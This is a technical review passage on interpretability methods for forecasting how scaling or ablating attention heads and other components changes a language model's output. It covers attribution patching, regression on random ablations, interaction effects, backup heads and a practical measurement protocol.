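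The control works best for components near the end of the model, which act mainly through their direct effect. The cultural-binding heads lie much earlier and probably influence the answer mostly through later layers. Holding all of those layers fixed would block the heads' useful effect along with any response that counteracts it. Researchers could instead hold fixed only the components they suspect counteract the heads, but the remaining components might then respond differently, as they seem to have done when Gupta and colleagues blocked the main backup head in Pythia-1B.

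Holding later components at their normal outputs puts the model in an artificial state, which becomes more artificial as the scale factor grows. Factors close to 1, such as 0.75 and 1.25, keep the model nearer to its usual behaviour. They also test symmetry directly. If these two factors change the score by equal and opposite amounts, one local slope is enough to describe small changes in either direction.

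## Methods for predicting the effect, and how they fare

Measuring response curves directly takes one run of the model for every combination of component, scale factor and prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations on one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, far too many to test one by one. Forecasting methods replace most of those runs with a calculation. They differ mainly in how much of the later components' response they include.

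### From the direct effect to the local slope

The direct effect includes none of that response. The local slope includes part of it, and a backward pass through the model gives it for every component at once. This pass computes the derivative of the score with respect to each component's output o, and

local slope = o · (derivative of the score with respect to o)

The derivative sums the component's effects on the score along every path, including paths through later components and the final normalisation. Multiplying this derivative by s − 1, where s is the scaling factor, gives the predicted change in the score.

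Attribution patching uses the same derivative to predict the effect of replacing o with the component's output on another prompt. It multiplies the derivative by the difference between the two outputs. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components the model has.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 logit. A later component cancels 40% of the head's output, but the amount it cancels stops growing once the head reaches 1.5 times its normal strength. A backup component is inactive until the head falls below half its normal strength, then adds an amount that grows steadily to 0.3 logits when the head is fully removed.

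| Scale factor | Direct-effect forecast | Local-slope forecast | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 1.25 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 2 | +1.00 | +0.60 | +0.80 |

The local slope, which is the derivative at s = 1, is exact for s between 0.5 and 1.5 because it includes the proportional opposition. It predicts twice the true loss from removal because it omits the backup, and too small a gain from doubling because the opposition does not keep growing. Neither error can be detected from the slope itself.

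The slope can still be a large improvement over the direct effect. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, extrapolating from the first quarter of the reduction came much closer to the true loss.

### Why gradients overlook some components

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues examined where attribution patching fails in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They looked mainly for false negatives, meaning components that matter but get a low estimate, and found two common causes.

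Saturation is one cause of error in gradient-based predictions. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and converts the resulting scores into attention weights. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and one gets 99.75% because its score is 6 higher. If a new query removes that advantage, the position's share falls to 50%. But near 99.75%, small changes in the score barely change the attention, so the predicted fall based on the gradient is only 1.5 percentage points.

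The correction recalculates the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, then uses the gradient for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It helps less with rescaling, because a rescaled head changes the attention weights of later heads through the residual stream, and the correction doesn't recalculate those weights.

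The other cause is cancellation, which follows directly from self-repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To keep cancellation from lowering a component's estimated effect, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. When they block the layer that compensates, the cancellation disappears and the component gets a high estimate. They average the absolute values of all the estimates. The estimates improved most strikingly for three neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

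This average helps find important components but doesn't predict the size or direction of their effect. Suppose the head above is in a ten-layer model, one layer does all the compensating, and the gradients are otherwise accurate. The method then gives 0.2, twice the true total effect, and discards the sign. Kramár and colleagues tested only how well their methods rank components, and they recommend measuring the effects of the top-ranked ones by actually replacing them. They also expect gradients to work less well for whole layers than for heads or neurons, because curvature causes more error when the change is larger.

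### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

A researcher can also learn the effects from many ablations instead of one derivative. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed a method called COAR that works as follows:

1. Choose a random few per cent of the model's parts, set their weights to zero and record the score on an example.
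2. Repeat this many thousands of times with different random sets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the score from which parts were present.

Each part's coefficient estimates how much it adds to the score. To predict the score after a new ablation, the researcher adds up the coefficients of the remaining parts.

For GPT-2, the parts were 64,512 weight vectors, each much smaller than a head, and the test texts were short children's stories. The team fitted the model to 200,000 random ablations that each removed 2.5% of the parts. The forecasts' correlation with the true scores averaged 0.85 on new ablations of the same size, 0.89 when the ablations removed 1% of the parts, and 0.83 when they removed 5%.

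For Phi-2, a Microsoft model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the team used 100,000 ablations of 55,552 larger parts. The average correlation was 0.66 at both 1% and 2.5%, and 0.58 at 5%. A correlation of 0.66 means the forecast accounts for a little under half of the variation between ablations. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so forecasts that were all double the true effect could still have a correlation of 1.

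The regression accounts for some interaction between parts because it estimates each part's effect while others are missing. In an image classifier, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of separate ablations.

Backups remain a problem because randomly removed sets rarely contain both a component and its backup. Suppose either of two components can supply 1 logit alone, so the model loses that logit only when both are missing. With 2.5% of components missing, removing one of the two does harm only when the other is also missing, which is about one case in 40, so each gets a coefficient of about 0.025. Adding the coefficients predicts that removing both will lose 0.05 logits, but the true loss is 1.

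COAR's training data also contain only complete ablations. Using its coefficients to predict the effect of halving or doubling a component assumes that the effect changes linearly with the component's scale, which these data do not test.

### When a component's effect depends on the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much a component's effect changes with its surroundings. They compare two experiments on a pair of prompts:

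- Removal: run the model on the normal prompt, but give the component its output from the other prompt. The removal effect is the fall in the score.
- Insertion: run the model on the other prompt, but give the component its output from the normal prompt. The insertion effect is the rise in the score.

The interaction is the removal effect minus the insertion effect. It arises because information also reaches later layers by a route the team calls the bypass, which goes around the component through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer.

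Suppose the component and the bypass each carry 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the other. If the later computation triples their sum, removal lowers the score from 6 to 3 and insertion raises it from 0 to 3. Both effects are 3, so the interaction is 0. If the later computation squares their sum, removal lowers the score from 4 to 1 and insertion raises it from 0 to 1, so the interaction is 2.

The general formula is

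interaction = (change in component) · (average curvature) · (change in bypass)

where the curvature is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. An affine computation, meaning a fixed linear map plus a constant, has no curvature, so the interaction vanishes however large the changes are. Otherwise it can grow with the size of both changes. In six heads of GPT-2 small, it grew almost in proportion as the team moved each head's output from its normal value towards its value on the other prompt.

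The interaction measures whether a component's effect carries over from one context to another. A zero interaction doesn't rule out self-repair. If a later component always cancels 70% of a head's output, the later computation is affine, and both removal and insertion have 30% of the expected effect. A zero interaction also doesn't prove that the response curve is straight, because a later unit could respond nonlinearly to the component while ignoring the bypass.

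Ranking heads by each of the two effects often gives different orders. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and 0.919 on the name task when the prompts swap the two names. It fell to 0.509 when the other prompt used three unrelated names. The same comparison gave 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and a task about completing a range of years gave 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

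Name mover 9.9 is an extreme case. Inserting its output raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.29. The interaction is −2.28.

A negative interaction could indicate a backup, but it isn't reliable evidence of one. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers all have negative interactions, but three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet the effect of removing it rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are also removed.

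When several components change together, each pair and each larger group can add its own interaction effect. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.19, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads at once lowered the logit difference by only 3.68. This is because the other heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

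Measuring every possible interaction among n components takes 2ⁿ runs, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution*. This is impractical, since the 26 circuit heads alone would need about 67 million runs. Their method instead learns to rank components by importance, by training on component sets of many sizes. It scored 5.6 on a benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This is a large advance in choosing which components to study, but the ranking doesn't give the size of any component's effect.

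### Removing a known set to find its backups

If a researcher already knows the main components, the search for backups becomes much cheaper. For their proof that a dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model, Gong and colleagues use a main component, a backup and a score of

base + q + (1 − q) × a

Here q is 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is missing, and a is defined the same way for the backup. The table shows how far the score is above its base.

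| | Backup present | Backup removed |
|---|---|---|
| Main component present | 1 | 1 |
| Main component removed | 1 | 0 |

In the intact model, removing the backup does not change the score, and the derivative with respect to a is 1 − q = 0. A component with no connection to the score gives the same two results.

The proof is about identifying backups and does not rule out accurate forecasts of a single removal. If q falls smoothly as the main component weakens, the derivative with respect to q is 1 − a = 0, so the local slope correctly predicts that weakening the main component alone will have no effect. The separate measurements do not capture the loss of 1 logit from removing both components.

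Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate's effect before and after removing the main set:

score = effect size with the main set removed − effect size with the main set present

The effect size is the variance of the change in logits across the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the model normally gives it. A change that raises all logits equally therefore counts as zero, and the effect size can be computed without knowing the right answer.

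The difference between a candidate's two effects includes every interaction between the candidate and any part of the main set, so the method doesn't need to measure each one separately. For GPT-2 small, this takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the normal one. Measuring only the interactions with each single name mover takes 567 and does slightly worse. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

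Given the three name movers, the method ranked the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup had a 94.1% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. The best attribution method that used only the intact model, the layer-blocking version of attribution patching, scored 0.665. Four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads.

Most of the gain comes from comparing the model before and after removing the name movers. When the researchers computed the layer-blocking estimate in both states and took the difference, it reached 0.938. A gradient can therefore find backups almost as well, provided someone first removes the right heads.

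Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers gave 0.93, compared with the earlier 0.665. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only measurements of one component at a time. But the ranking was worse at choosing a set of heads whose removal has the same effect as removing the backups. When the researchers removed its top eight heads along with the name movers, the logit difference was 1.79 away from the result of removing the known backups instead. The gap was 0.99 for the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, which is still large, and 1.24 for random heads.

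Results elsewhere are weaker, including those for induction in the eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Gong and colleagues also compared the scores with the amount of repair each head contributed in 12 test cases covering four kinds of head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of them, but it averaged only 0.12. The score is therefore useful for finding candidate heads in one well-studied circuit, but it does not reliably predict how much a given head will restore.

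The method also depends on choosing the right main set. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC from 0.941 to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Using the circuit's induction heads as the main set instead gave 0.36, worse than chance. For a behaviour that nobody has traced, a researcher would first have to find the main components by some other method, and self-repair makes these components harder to find too.

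### Updating the slope after each step

A slope becomes less reliable as the model moves away from the point where the slope was measured. Researchers can reduce this error by taking a small step, measuring the slope again and continuing. In the earlier example of the head with a capped opponent and a backup, a single slope predicted a loss of 0.60 from removal. With five steps of 0.2, the measured slopes are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, which gives a predicted loss of 0.36. The true loss is 0.30, and smaller steps would bring the prediction closer to it.

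Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* to make models perform a task without examples in the prompt. They add fixed amounts to a few "neurons", their term for single entries in the outputs of attention heads. They use a gradient to choose which neurons to change, then recalculate the effects with the changes in place and adjust both the choice of neurons and the amounts, for up to 50 steps.

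The first test of how far the initial gradient could be trusted used English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, with neurons sampled from the 16 with the highest predicted benefit. Changing some of these neurons lowered the score of the right word, and the score often varied nonlinearly with the size of the change. For pairs of neurons in different layers, the best amount to change one depended on how much the other was changed.

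With 64 neurons, updating raised average accuracy from 53–74% to 86–98% across three models and two groups of tasks. With several thousand neurons, the gain was smaller, from 80–88% to 89–99%. This is good evidence that updating helps to design an intervention. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a better forecast, because the version without updating had to multiply all its changes by one shared factor, while the full method could set each amount separately.

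Stepwise forecasting rarely makes sense for a single component. Five steps take five forward and five backward passes. Running the model at the desired scale factor takes one forward pass and gives the exact result for that prompt. Updating the forecast is worthwhile when a researcher must choose among many changes and the best choice depends on the changes already made.

### A practical way to measure the response

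It therefore makes sense to use forecasts to choose components, then measure the size of their effects directly. The table assumes 200 prompts and six scale factors: 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.

| Step | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate direct effects and local slopes | 200 forward and 200 backward passes for all components | Backups and bends away from s = 1 |
| Run the model at each scale factor | 1,200 forward passes per component | Bends between or beyond the tested values |
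| Repeat with all later components frozen | Almost nothing | Which later components responded |
| Repeat with only suspected compensators frozen | 1,200 forward passes per group | Substitutes that respond only because of the freezing |
| Change several components together | 200 forward passes per combination | Combinations that nobody tried |

The scale factors tested should include the one the researcher plans to use. If the slope from the first step predicts the response at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, a straight line describes the response reasonably well over that range. If the prediction fails only at 0, a likely reason is that a backup component has become active, or that a component that normally counteracts the rescaled one has no counteracting effect left to lose.

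The third step takes little compute because components add their outputs to the residual stream. If the outputs of all later components stay fixed, the final stream is the normal one plus (s − 1) times the component's output. A researcher who saved both vectors from the normal run can compute this sum, apply the final normalisation and read off the score without running the model again. For a component in an early layer, freezing only the suspected compensators is more informative but requires new runs.

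The effect of changing several components together has to be measured directly, even when changing each one alone seems to have little effect, as with the name movers and their backups. Ten components form 45 pairs, so testing each pair at one strength on 200 prompts takes 9,000 forward passes. If the main components are known, conditional co-ablation can narrow down which combinations to test.

Results should include the spread over prompts as well as the average. Suppose removing a head lowers the score by 0.6 logits on half of the prompts and has no effect on the rest. The average loss is 0.3, and a forecast of 0.3 is wrong by 0.3 on every prompt. Testing more prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce that error. Useful figures are the range of the middle 80% of responses at each scale factor and the share of prompts on which the score moves opposite to the forecast.

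The fairest way to test a correction is on prompts that weren't used to calculate it. The researcher can calculate the correction, such as the ratio of the total effect to the direct effect, on the first 100 prompts and apply it to the other 100. The errors on the second set show how well the correction works on similar text, but not how well it would work on a different task, where other components may respond.
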